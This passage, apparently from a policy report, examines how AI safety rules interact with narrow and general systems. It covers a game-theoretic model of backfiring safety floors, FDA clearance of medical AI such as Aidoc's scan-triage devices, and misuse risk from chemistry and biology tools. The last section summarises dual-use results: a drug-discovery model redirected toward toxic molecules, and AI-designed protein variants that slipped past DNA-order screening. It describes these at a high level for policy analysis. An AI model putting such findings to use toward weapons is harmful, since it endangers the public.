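The specialist moves last, so its decision is the easiest to solve first. Adding x units to the generalist's model brings it x in revenue and costs it 0.5x². Its profit is highest at x = 1, where it earns 0.5. Adding 0.8 or 1.2 would earn it 0.48. Without a rule, the specialist therefore adds 1 whatever the generalist has done.

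The generalist can foresee this. If it invests β_0, final safety will be β_0 + 1 and its profit will be β_0 + 1 − 0.5β_0², which is largest at β_0 = 1. Final safety is then 2, and each firm earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 1.6 and puts the duty on the specialist alone. Although the product already exceeds this level, the rule lowers final safety from 2 to 1.6, because the generalist can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 1.6. The generalist then earns 1.6 with no costs, more than the 1.5 it earned before. The specialist's revenue is also 1.6, but its costs are 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28. It still takes part, because the remaining profit of 0.32 is better than nothing.

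Adding a floor of 1 on the generalist to the floor of 1.6 on the specialist prevents this. The generalist has to invest 1, the specialist adds the 1 it would have added anyway, and final safety returns to 2. In this example, a lower floor on the generalist would also work if it weren't too low. With a floor of 0.4, the generalist could invest only 0.4 and earn 1.6 − 0.08 = 1.52, which is more than the 1.5 it earns by investing 1. With a floor of 0.45, it would earn just under 1.5 by investing the minimum, so it would invest 1 instead.

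The table adds three stricter rules.

| Floor on generalist | Floor on specialist | Generalist invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | None | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| None | 4 | 1.17 | 2.83 | 4 | 3.31 | 0 |
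| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety. But with a floor of 4, the generalist invests only enough to stop the specialist from walking away, and keeps all the profit. Floors of 2 and 4 on the two firms produce the same level of safety, and both firms earn more than they would without any rule.

The firms can't reach that last outcome just by promising to invest. If the generalist invested 2 and no rule bound the specialist, the specialist would add only 1 and earn 2.5 instead of 2. The generalist would be left with 1, so it would not invest 2. With both floors in place, each firm can count on the other to invest the required amount. Laufer and colleagues suggest this might help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

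### The two general results

The first result is that weak rules can make the product less safe. In the safety-only game, whenever both firms get some share of the revenue, there is a floor that lowers final safety when it applies only to the specialist. Any such floor is below the safety level the product would have reached without a rule, because a product that meets a higher floor can't be less safe than before.

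In the worked example, every floor between 1.5 and 2 backfires. The range shrinks to between 1.8 and 2 if the generalist gets 20% of the revenue, and widens to between about 1.22 and 2 if it gets 80%. A generalist with a larger share normally does more of the safety work, so it has more to withdraw.

Second, a suitable pair of floors makes both firms richer and the product safer. In the safety-only game, this holds for any revenue split that gives both firms a share. Laufer and colleagues prove it for floors slightly above what the firms would have chosen, with the specialist's floor raised twice as much as the generalist's so that both do extra work. Larger increases can also work, as with the floors of 2 and 4 in the worked example.

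The journal version, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, lets the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Write α for performance and β for safety. Then r_α and r_β are the revenue from a unit of each, and c_αα and c_ββ are their cost coefficients. The interaction term, c_αβ, is positive if work on one makes the other more expensive and negative if it makes the other cheaper. A backfiring floor exists if, for both firms,

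c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β)

This condition ensures that both firms would invest in safety and performance without a rule. If both cost coefficients are 0.5 and customers pay equally for safety and performance, c_αβ must be below 0.5. If customers pay four times as much for performance, the limit falls to 0.125. The second result needs the stricter condition that the absolute value of c_αβ is below the same limit. If safety and performance strongly support each other, the firms may already be investing enough that floors would not raise their profits.

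These results show that floors can backfire, but not that they often do. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms bargained over the revenue after learning of the rule. Backfiring occurred under all three bargaining methods they tried, but only for a narrow set of floors and with modest losses of safety. Floors that benefited both firms were more common.

### One general-purpose model, several uses

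The proofs cover a single specialist, but a general-purpose model usually serves many fields. The game's payoffs account for this by adding up the generalist's revenue from each field. Suppose the generalist in the worked example supplies three identical specialists, which make a medical, a legal and a financial tool. Its safety work now earns revenue from all three, so without a rule it invests 3. Each specialist adds 1, so every tool reaches a safety of 4.

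Suppose the regulator then sets a floor for the medical tool alone.

| Floor on the medical tool | Generalist invests | Safety of the medical tool | Safety of the other two tools | Generalist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 3.6 | 2 | 3.6 | 3 | 7.6 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 8.5 |

Once the medical specialist has to make up any shortfall, the generalist gains extra revenue from its safety work in only two fields, so it cuts its investment from 3 to 2. With the weak floor, all three tools become less safe. The strict floor makes the medical tool safer, but the legal and financial tools still become less safe. A law that covers only sensitive uses could therefore reduce safety in uses it doesn't cover. A floor of 3 on the generalist would prevent this.

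### What the game leaves out

The roles of generalist and specialist are fixed in the game, so a developer can't choose between a general and a narrow product, and the switching comparison from the first section never arises. The game therefore can't be used to test the claim that rules steer developers toward narrow systems.

The result can also change if the specialist has an alternative. Suppose it could earn 1 by training its own narrow model. Under the floor of 1.6, the generalist would then have to invest about 0.5 to keep the specialist as a customer. That would leave the generalist with a profit of about 1.47, less than the 1.5 it earns by investing 1, so the rule would no longer backfire. The specialist's ability to train its own model thus constrains the generalist, even if the specialist never uses it.

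Safety is also a single number in the game, and a unit from one firm can replace a unit from the other. That is often unrealistic. Laufer's Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The software company can check the summaries against clinical practice, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the general-purpose model. If the model's developer skips that work, the software company may be unable to replace it at any price. The game also assumes that the specialist can't make the model less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that fine-tuning sometimes does.

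The game's assumption that customers pay for every unit of safety matters most for misuse risk. The assumption is plausible for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but customers may pay much less for safeguards that protect strangers from a chemical attack. If they paid nothing for such safeguards and firms provided none, a weak rule could not backfire, because safety could not fall further. The backfiring result is therefore most relevant to harms that customers already pay to avoid.

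In the game, enforcement is perfect and the regulator can measure safety exactly. Suppose the specialist sometimes ignores the floor of 1.6 and adds only the 1 it prefers. A generalist that invested nothing would then earn either 1.6 or 1, so it would expect to beat its usual 1.5 only if it thought the specialist would comply more than five times in six. Poor enforcement therefore makes backfiring less likely, but more damaging if the generalist overestimates compliance, because final safety could drop to 1.

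Competition might remove the problem. Laufer and colleagues note that specialists could choose among rival generalists and favour those that had invested enough in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. In this model, regulation does not backfire, and a minimum safety level for either the provider or the firms raises investment in safety. However, a strict minimum lowers profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

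Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier game, which used simpler costs and didn't model competition and bargaining directly. Laufer and colleagues simulated bargaining over revenue and still found backfiring, so the costs and the competition may matter more. Tsoy's game covers ordinary errors such as bad advice and excludes catastrophic risks. Neither game uses data on what AI companies actually spend on safety, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

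The journal version draws comparisons with other industries. Investigators documented fatal crashes involving delivery firms hired by Amazon, which denied liability, saying the contractors were responsible. This resembles a generalist leaving safety to a specialist, but it does not show that a safety floor caused Amazon to do less. The journal version also cites American court cases of the 1990s in which the internet service Prodigy was liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe, which did not moderate, was not. Those rulings discouraged moderation by penalising the company that tried it, which differs from a company relying on another to meet a floor.

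### Laws on uses and laws on models

In the game, the main risk of a law that regulates only uses is a weak standard. If a regulator sets a floor that existing products already meet, expecting it to do no harm, the generalist has a reason to cut back. A stricter floor avoids this for the regulated product but can leave the specialist with almost no profit. That would make adapting general-purpose models for sensitive fields less attractive, which is the opposite of what supporters of steering want.

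A law that regulates only models never backfires in this game. In the worked example, a safety floor of 2 for the generalist raises final safety to 3, and the specialist's profit rises from 1.5 to 2.5 because it receives a safer model without paying for the improvement. If firms could choose their role, this would encourage some to become specialists, but somebody would still have to build the general-purpose model they adapt. If the floor were above about 2.73, the generalist would lose money and withdraw, leaving the specialist with nothing to adapt.

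A rule on models also has this effect only if it requires safety work. The floors in the game are levels of safety, whereas many real duties require a company to document a model or report incidents. A generalist could comply with those duties and still leave the safety work to its customers. The EU puts duties on both developers and their customers, and it may provide a test when its rules for listed high-risk uses begin in December 2027. Researchers could check whether general-purpose developers then do less testing and filtering for those uses, and whether their customers do enough to make up for it.

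## Medical devices: a regime that already approves AI one use at a time

The United States was approving medical AI one use at a time long before general-purpose models existed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device before a company can sell it, and its list of AI-enabled devices goes back to 1995. A company gets permission to sell a device for a stated purpose, such as spotting a blocked artery on a brain scan. To sell the software for finding tumours as well, it normally has to go back to the FDA with new evidence. Each new use therefore adds regulatory work, while the EU's duties on general-purpose models stay roughly the same however many uses a model has, so the FDA's approach should do more to keep products narrow.

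### How the FDA clears a device

A device's *intended use* is the purpose the company claims for it. The company must also state which patients, scans and conditions the device is for. Most companies then use the *510(k)* procedure, in which they show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. They don't have to prove independently that the new device benefits patients. If a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, the company can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category that can include later devices. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

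One De Novo decision can open the way for many later devices. In 2018 the FDA used one to authorise software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blockage in a large artery. It has since cleared 85 more devices in the same category, from 27 groups of manufacturers, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Some of them check for conditions unrelated to stroke.

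Each added condition needs its own evidence, so a broader device costs more to clear. Suppose, to use invented figures, that every application costs $500,000 plus $100,000 for the evidence on each condition. Clearing a device for one condition would cost $600,000, and clearing it for eleven would cost $1.6 million in a single application or $6.6 million in eleven separate ones. The company would leave out any condition likely to earn it less than $100,000, even if its model could already detect that condition.

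### What is on the list

Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026, 96.2% of them through the 510(k) pathway. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, so the cost of clearance has not stopped the industry growing. In Europe, approvals of AI devices showed no sustained change after the EU announced its AI Act.

Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the entries, followed by cardiology with 9.5% and neurology with 4.5%. Hospitals have large collections of standardised images, which suit machine learning, but the rules probably favour radiology too. Radiology firms can use many earlier devices as predicates, which makes it easier to get permission for another imaging tool than for the first device of its kind. Only 1.5% of radiology entries took the De Novo or premarket approval routes, compared with 11.2% in other fields.

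The list has fewer separate products than entries, because a company gets a new entry each time the FDA clears a new version. Alshahrani estimates that the 1,614 entries represent 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging systems, which typically use AI for jobs such as reducing noise in the picture.

The length of the list is weak evidence that the rules made medical AI narrow, because for most of those thirty years narrow systems were the only kind anyone knew how to build. The last two years are more useful evidence, since companies could choose to build on much broader models.

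The FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. There is no official count of devices built on foundation models, but FDA documents and company announcements show at least five clearances for such devices, four of them for one company. The consultancy Innolitics warns in *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* that clearance documents are often worded in ways that obscure the use of a foundation model. In July 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to label these devices, Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

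### One broad model, several narrow products

That company is Aidoc, an Israeli firm whose software checks scans and alerts hospital staff to urgent cases. Its newer products use a foundation model called CARE, which Aidoc fine-tunes for particular conditions. CARE is broader than any of these products, but Aidoc built it for medicine, so it isn't general-purpose in the way the models behind ChatGPT are.

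Aidoc announced the first clearance for rib fractures alone, and Innolitics dates it to December 2024. The FDA then cleared a version for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery (FDA, 2025). Two broader devices followed in 2026.

| FDA decision | What the device looks for | Number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Rib fractures | 1 |
| 30 May 2025 | Aortic dissection | 1 |
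| 7 January 2026 | Urgent conditions and injuries such as appendicitis, kidney injury and pelvic fracture | 11 |
| 26 March 2026 | Collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, shoulder fracture or dislocation | 4 |

The approval tightly limits the 11-finding device, according to its clearance documents (FDA, 2026). The software receives CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis from adults and flags any of the 11 findings that are suspected. It also sends low-quality preview images marked as unsuitable for diagnosis. A radiologist still reads every scan in full. The model is locked, so it doesn't keep learning from the scans it processes in use.

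Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 scans from six American sites. About half of each set showed the condition. Some scans were used for more than one finding, so the company needed 1,769 in total rather than 3,080. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. Depending on the condition, the software detected 94% to 99.3% of cases (its *sensitivity*) and did not flag 95.7% to 99.3% of the scans without the condition (its *specificity*).

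Those are strong results, but a larger share of the software's alerts will be false in a hospital, where most scans don't show any given condition. In the test, its sensitivity for appendicitis was 97.9% and its specificity 97.8%, and about 98% of its appendicitis alerts were correct. If only 20 of every 1,000 scans showed appendicitis, the software would catch nearly all 20 but would also flag about 22 of the other 980, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong.

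Adding findings also adds false alarms. If the errors for the 11 findings were independent, about 24% of scans with none of these conditions would trigger at least one alert. The true figure could be lower, since the errors may overlap, but the published results include rates only for each finding separately.

Aidoc had to apply again to add four more findings. The FDA summary describes a similar study, with another 280 scans for each finding. The earlier application had taken 16 weeks from receipt to decision, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database. Companies can avoid some repeat applications by getting the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, but the 11-finding device has no such plan. These plans often cover retraining a model on more data, and more than 110 authorised devices have one, as Allyn reports.

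The comparison with a predicate is fairly loose. The FDA accepted the 11-finding device as equivalent to Aidoc's aortic dissection tool, which looks for one condition and sends its alerts about four times faster. The conclusion of Aidoc's application summary describes both devices as looking for a type of blood clot in the lungs, which neither does. That description was probably left over from an earlier application.

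### What the rule changed

Aidoc's products suggest that the rule keeps each product narrow but lets the company broaden the model behind it. Aidoc has raised $150 million to develop its foundation model, CARE, plans to move all its products onto it, and wants it to cover 90% of clinically relevant diseases within three years, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures $150M to accelerate clinical-grade CARE*. Investors are paying for breadth because one model can support many narrow products. A foundation model can also learn a new task from less labelled data than a model trained from scratch, which makes each product cheaper to develop.

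Aidoc is also developing First Read, which analyses chest X-rays broadly. The FDA has given it a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up review, but for only four life-threatening findings (Imaging Technology News, 2026). First Read isn't yet cleared for sale. This suggests that Aidoc would sell broader products if the FDA let it, and therefore that the rule narrows what hospitals can buy.

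Other companies are expanding in similar steps. In September 2026, DeepHealth won clearance for software, built on a foundation model, that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). The same month, a2z Radiology AI won clearance for a device that checks abdomen and pelvis scans for ten findings, after an earlier clearance for seven (Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026)). By November it had a third device for the same type of scan.

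A comparison with Europe also suggests that the FDA's rules limit the range of products. In October 2025, petitioners asked the FDA for an alternative route to market, arguing that radiologists in the United States have fewer AI findings available than those in Europe. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reproduces a chart of the gap. However, the petitioners wanted lighter rules, and differences in how health systems buy software could explain part of the gap.

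Payment may be another reason hospitals prefer a cleared device. Since 1 October 2026, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has paid hospitals extra for eligible uses of Aidoc's 11-finding device. The extra payments are due to last three years (AuntMinnie).

### Chatbots that never sought clearance

The FDA's system covers products whose makers intend them for a medical purpose. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude currently fall outside it, even though people ask them medical questions. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a general chatbot is also relying on a product the FDA has not reviewed for that use.

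Medical device rules can reward companies for being general. Suppose a start-up wants to help people decide whether a rash is dangerous. An app for diagnosing rashes will probably need clearance, but an assistant that answers questions about rashes, recipes and tax returns may not. In that case, the inequality from the first section includes the full cost of clearance for the narrow product and none for the general one, so the rule pushes the start-up away from the narrow product.

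Some companies avoid FDA review by choosing a different task for their AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work. The glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added a generative feature that gives wellness advice and said the feature needed no FDA submission. Under guidance the FDA updated in 2026, software that analyses medical images still counts as a device, but some software that summarises a radiologist's written findings may not, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

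Europe has gone further in approving generative AI. In 2025 Prof. Valmed became the first product based on a large language model to be approved there as a medical device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. It uses a version of ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and published research, so the product is narrow even though the underlying model is general-purpose.

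### Why a narrow task is easier to test

Wang and colleagues offer the most careful argument for why narrow systems are easier to regulate. They argue that a bounded task allows three kinds of good practice in testing:

- The test can be *targeted*, because the evaluator knows what the system is supposed to do.
- It can be *well scoped*, because the evaluator knows what inputs the system will receive and what people will use it for.
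- It can be *reproducible*, because other evaluators can run the same inputs, compare the outputs with the same correct answers and calculate the same scores.

Aidoc's device fits this description well. Its target is which of 11 conditions a scan shows, and its inputs are CT scans of certain parts of the body. Another laboratory could repeat the test with the same scans and correct answers.

A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues argue that these scores are often loosely related to how well the model does a real job. A model might answer exam questions about appendicitis perfectly and still miss the condition when a patient describes the symptoms badly.

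The FDA reached a similar view in an August 2026 discussion paper. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) adds that these devices can perform several subtasks and change over time as companies update their models and prompts. The FDA is considering an approach, loosely based on how doctors qualify, that would combine benchmark tests with evidence from clinical use and test the finished product rather than the foundation model alone.

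Aidoc's device complicates one part of the argument, because Wang and colleagues count a general-purpose model as general-purpose even after fine-tuning. Despite CARE's breadth, the device could be tested within clear bounds because it accepts only certain scans and can produce only 11 kinds of alert. Testability seems to depend more on the limits on a system's inputs and outputs than on how its developer trained the model. If Aidoc let doctors type questions to CARE, the device would lose most of its testability.

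### How well companies actually test

A bounded task makes good testing possible, but the device record suggests that companies often don't do it. A study of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list found clinical performance studies for only 505 (55.9%) at the time of clearance, according to RAPS (2025). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that 24% of the 903 had no such study. Only 8% of the investigations were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the results, and 2% were randomised trials.

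Evidence that the devices improve patients' health is much rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found that only three of 1,357 cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that the team had expected little evidence, but more than this (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). A tool can flag appendicitis accurately without helping anyone, for instance if the surgeon would have seen the scan just as quickly without it.

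Weak testing seems to contribute to recalls. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, or 4.8%, as Alshahrani notes. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. That does not prove that the lack of validation caused the recalls, because a company that skips validation may also be careless in other ways.

A low recall rate isn't strong evidence of safety either, because a company can't recall a device until somebody notices a fault. Alshahrani cites an analysis of 943 adverse event reports linked to AI devices. Most described malfunctions and many involved user error, but the reports often lacked details such as where the event happened, so investigators could not easily tell whether the AI was at fault.

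It is also hard to know how a device will perform in a new hospital. The researchers who studied the 903 devices warned that a device validated in one region might not work as well on different patients elsewhere, though they did not measure this. Aidoc's test had a similar limitation. Its test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from the same hospitals as the training data, but from a different period. All six sites were in the United States, so the results are good evidence about similar hospitals but weaker evidence about very different settings, such as a rural clinic in Peru.

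These problems are consistent with Wang and colleagues' claim, which is only that bounded tasks make this kind of evaluation possible. Outsiders can identify the missing studies because each device has a stated purpose. They could not draw up a similar list for a general chatbot, because people would not agree on which of its thousands of medical uses needed a study.

### Responsibility, misuse and agents

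Approval for a stated use also makes it fairly clear who has to do what. When the FDA clears a device, the company named in the clearance letter must maintain a quality system and report harm linked to the device. Under Aidoc's clearance, the clinician who receives an alert must still look at the full scan.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a device on another's foundation model. Aidoc makes both, so it doesn't have this problem. For companies that don't, the FDA has suggested that the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information, but the device company would still have to show that its product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This puts the main duty on the company that adapts the model, which can backfire in the previous section's game if the standard is weak. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the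 makers of generative devices, rather than doctors, to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

The same approval provides very little information about misuse risk. Aidoc's application covered cybersecurity, including attempts to break into the software, but a test of whether a device detects appendicitis can't show what a malicious person could do with the underlying model. Aidoc's device would be just as hard to misuse without FDA clearance, because a list of suspected fractures is of little use to an attacker. Approving Prof. Valmed did not reduce the misuse risk of the general-purpose model it runs on, which people could reach through other products.

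Clearance has also provided little evidence about agentic risk so far, since a device like Aidoc's takes one simple action and then waits for a human. The FDA's discussion paper would give this risk more weight by rating devices partly on how independently they act, from providing information to acting without supervision. The FDA stresses on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the paper is not policy. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The agent has a single medical purpose, but its conversations are far more open-ended than a set of 11 alerts.

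## Chemistry and biology models: narrow and open to misuse

Being narrow isn't enough to make an AI system hard to misuse. Some narrow systems, trained on chemical or biological data, design new molecules and proteins that could be far more useful to an attacker than Aidoc's alerts. Smith, Rose and colleagues call AI-enabled biological tools "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*.

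### A drug-discovery model set to find poisons

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known counterexample. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that generated candidate drugs and steered away from molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons absent from the training data. Others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be even more poisonous.

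Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, which were selected by a computer's score. Such predictions are less reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data, and some of the candidates may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The list does include known weapons, so the software was finding some real poisons. But an attacker could already read about those weapons, and a design is only a small part of what an attack would need. According to the paper, causing serious harm would still take some expertise in chemistry or toxicology. The exercise showed that a narrow model could produce dangerous designs, but it did not measure how much the model would help an attacker.

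The result is still a serious problem for the claim that narrow systems are harder to misuse. The researchers got it without making the software any broader. A company that designs medicines needs to know which molecules are poisonous, and that knowledge can also help someone who wants a poison. Removing unrelated knowledge from a model, such as history or computer code, would not have made misuse harder.

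### Protein design and the screening of DNA orders

Turning a protein design into a real protein usually requires ordering DNA from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers use software to check orders for sequences linked to dangerous proteins or pathogens. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could produce variants of such sequences that this software would miss.

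Heise online reports that researchers used open-source design software to create more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, and that thousands got through. Such software checks for similarity to known threats, and its makers had not necessarily designed it to recognise engineered versions.

The team then worked with the screening providers to fix the software. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, meaning the variants most likely to work like the original protein, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. As in the chemistry exercise, the variants existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

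This study is more encouraging than the 2022 one because it ended with a repair to the screening software, but the design tools stayed freely available and as capable as before. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it will be harder to predict whether a newly designed protein would be dangerous when no known protein resembles it.

### How many tools cause concern

Two experiments can't show how common the problem is. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out by building an index of biological tools. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, in eight categories such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They then scored 57 of the most advanced on capabilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available they were.

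RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that someone should examine them case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. At least eight of the 13 red tools (over 60%) were open source. Several predict mutations that could help a virus escape immunity, information that vaccine designers also want.

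The assessors chose the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the 23% rated red is probably higher than the share among all 1,131. The ratings are based on what each tool appears able to do, and Zakaria recommends that researchers urgently test the priority tools more thoroughly. Even so, half of these advanced biology tools raised no immediate concern. Knowing that a tool is narrow or that it works in biology is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe.

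The newest count of safeguards, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard against misuse. That 3.2% includes most of the leading general-purpose language models, which Epoch AI also counted because they can do biology.

| Models | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose language models | 95% |
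| All other models in the database | 1.4% |

These percentages imply that only about 17 of the other models had a safeguard. Developers had published risk assessments for 2.5% of all the models. Nearly all the general-purpose models therefore have some protection against misuse, while almost none of the narrow ones do, which is the opposite of what people usually hope for from narrow systems.

The gap exaggerates the danger partly because many biology models probably don't need a safeguard, such as those that only predict how well an industrial enzyme will tolerate heat. Epoch AI may also have missed a few safeguards. It relied on published papers and used AI to extract most of the information, and its staff checked every model recorded as having a safeguard but not every model recorded as having none.

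In another respect, the gap understates the problem, because Epoch AI did not judge whether the safeguards work. Leading language models mostly rely on access limits and on filters that check requests and answers during use. Only 6% of the biology models with safeguards use such filters. Their developers more often train the models further or leave out dangerous data, and a user with a copy of the weights may be able to undo both.

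Safeguards are harder to add to narrow tools partly because the inputs tend to reveal less about the user's purpose. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon often has to describe the goal in words, which a filter can check. A protein-design tool typically receives only a technical specification, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker could submit the same one.

A developer can't recall a dangerous biology tool once people have downloaded it, and estimates of how many tools can be downloaded vary. Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of the models it examined and open code for running 58%, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most biological AI tools are open-weight. The two estimates cover different sets of models.

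### Which rules cover them

Most chemistry and biology models fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however much computing power they use, because they don't generate language or turn text into images or video. Yet the EU's code of practice treats biological weapons as a systemic risk. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that companies could reasonably conclude that the AI Act doesn't apply to their biology models, and so leave out safeguards. CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap* describes the problem as an ambiguity that the Commission could fix with more guidance.

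Foundation models such as ESM3 are the strongest candidates for the Commission's exception for very versatile models. ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins and can support many biology projects. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, according to PulseAugur's *Paper argues EU AI Act misses regulating biological AI models like ESM3*.

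Reclassifying such models would achieve little by itself. The largest biology-specific training runs for which Epoch AI has estimates used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for the systemic-risk tier. The developer of such a model still wouldn't have to test whether it could help someone make a weapon, unless the Commission designated it as posing a systemic risk.

The United States briefly had a stricter reporting rule for biology models than for general ones. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

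Even that lower limit would have missed many tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions whether training compute is a good guide to a biology tool's risk, and Epoch AI finds that a lack of good data limits these models more than a lack of computing power. Most developers are university groups spread across many countries, and hundreds of laboratories would find it much harder to agree on voluntary commitments than the handful of large companies that make chatbots.

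Other laws apply when someone tries to make something. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans producing poisons for use as weapons, whatever software designed them. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025 (Baker McKenzie, *EU Biotech Act Unveiled*, 2025). According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, it would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk biotechnology products and for benchtop machines that make DNA. It would also create an advisory group to monitor new biological risks, including those from AI models. The Council of the EU's copy of the proposal says that some countries have no screening rules and others have differing rules.

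Mandatory screening of DNA orders would apply whether a dangerous design came from a narrow tool, a chatbot or a textbook, so it fits this risk better than a rule based on how general a model is. But screeners can flag only what their software recognises, as the 2025 study showed. Screening also doesn't cover toxic chemicals, because they aren't ordered as DNA.

Some proposals would restrict the tools themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has published a framework for managed access, in which developers would check who users are before giving them more access to riskier tools (NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). In August 2026 RAND proposed a broader set of nine strategies aimed at the different groups who might use AI to make a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

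None of this shows that the EU's exemption has led anyone to build a dangerous tool. Most of the university groups would have built biology models anyway, like developer C in the first section. But the exemption covers both a weather model and a red-rated biology tool, so it favours narrow systems regardless of how much harm they could do.

### The case that general models are more dangerous

One argument for worrying more about general-purpose models is that fewer people can use the specialized ones. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), users of an advanced biology tool typically have to know which tool suits the task, prepare the input correctly, run the software by typing commands, write their own scripts and interpret technical results, and they often have to combine several tools. Someone without training in both biology and computing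 would probably get stuck early.

A general-purpose model can help with each of these steps in plain language, and with the laboratory work that follows. It can be dangerous without advancing biology, because it lets more people use what already exists. On this view, the safety claim holds for most people, since novices can't misuse a narrow tool they can't operate. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers whose products include these general-purpose models, so this argument doesn't serve its members' interests.

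The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This precaution does not show whether the models would have helped.

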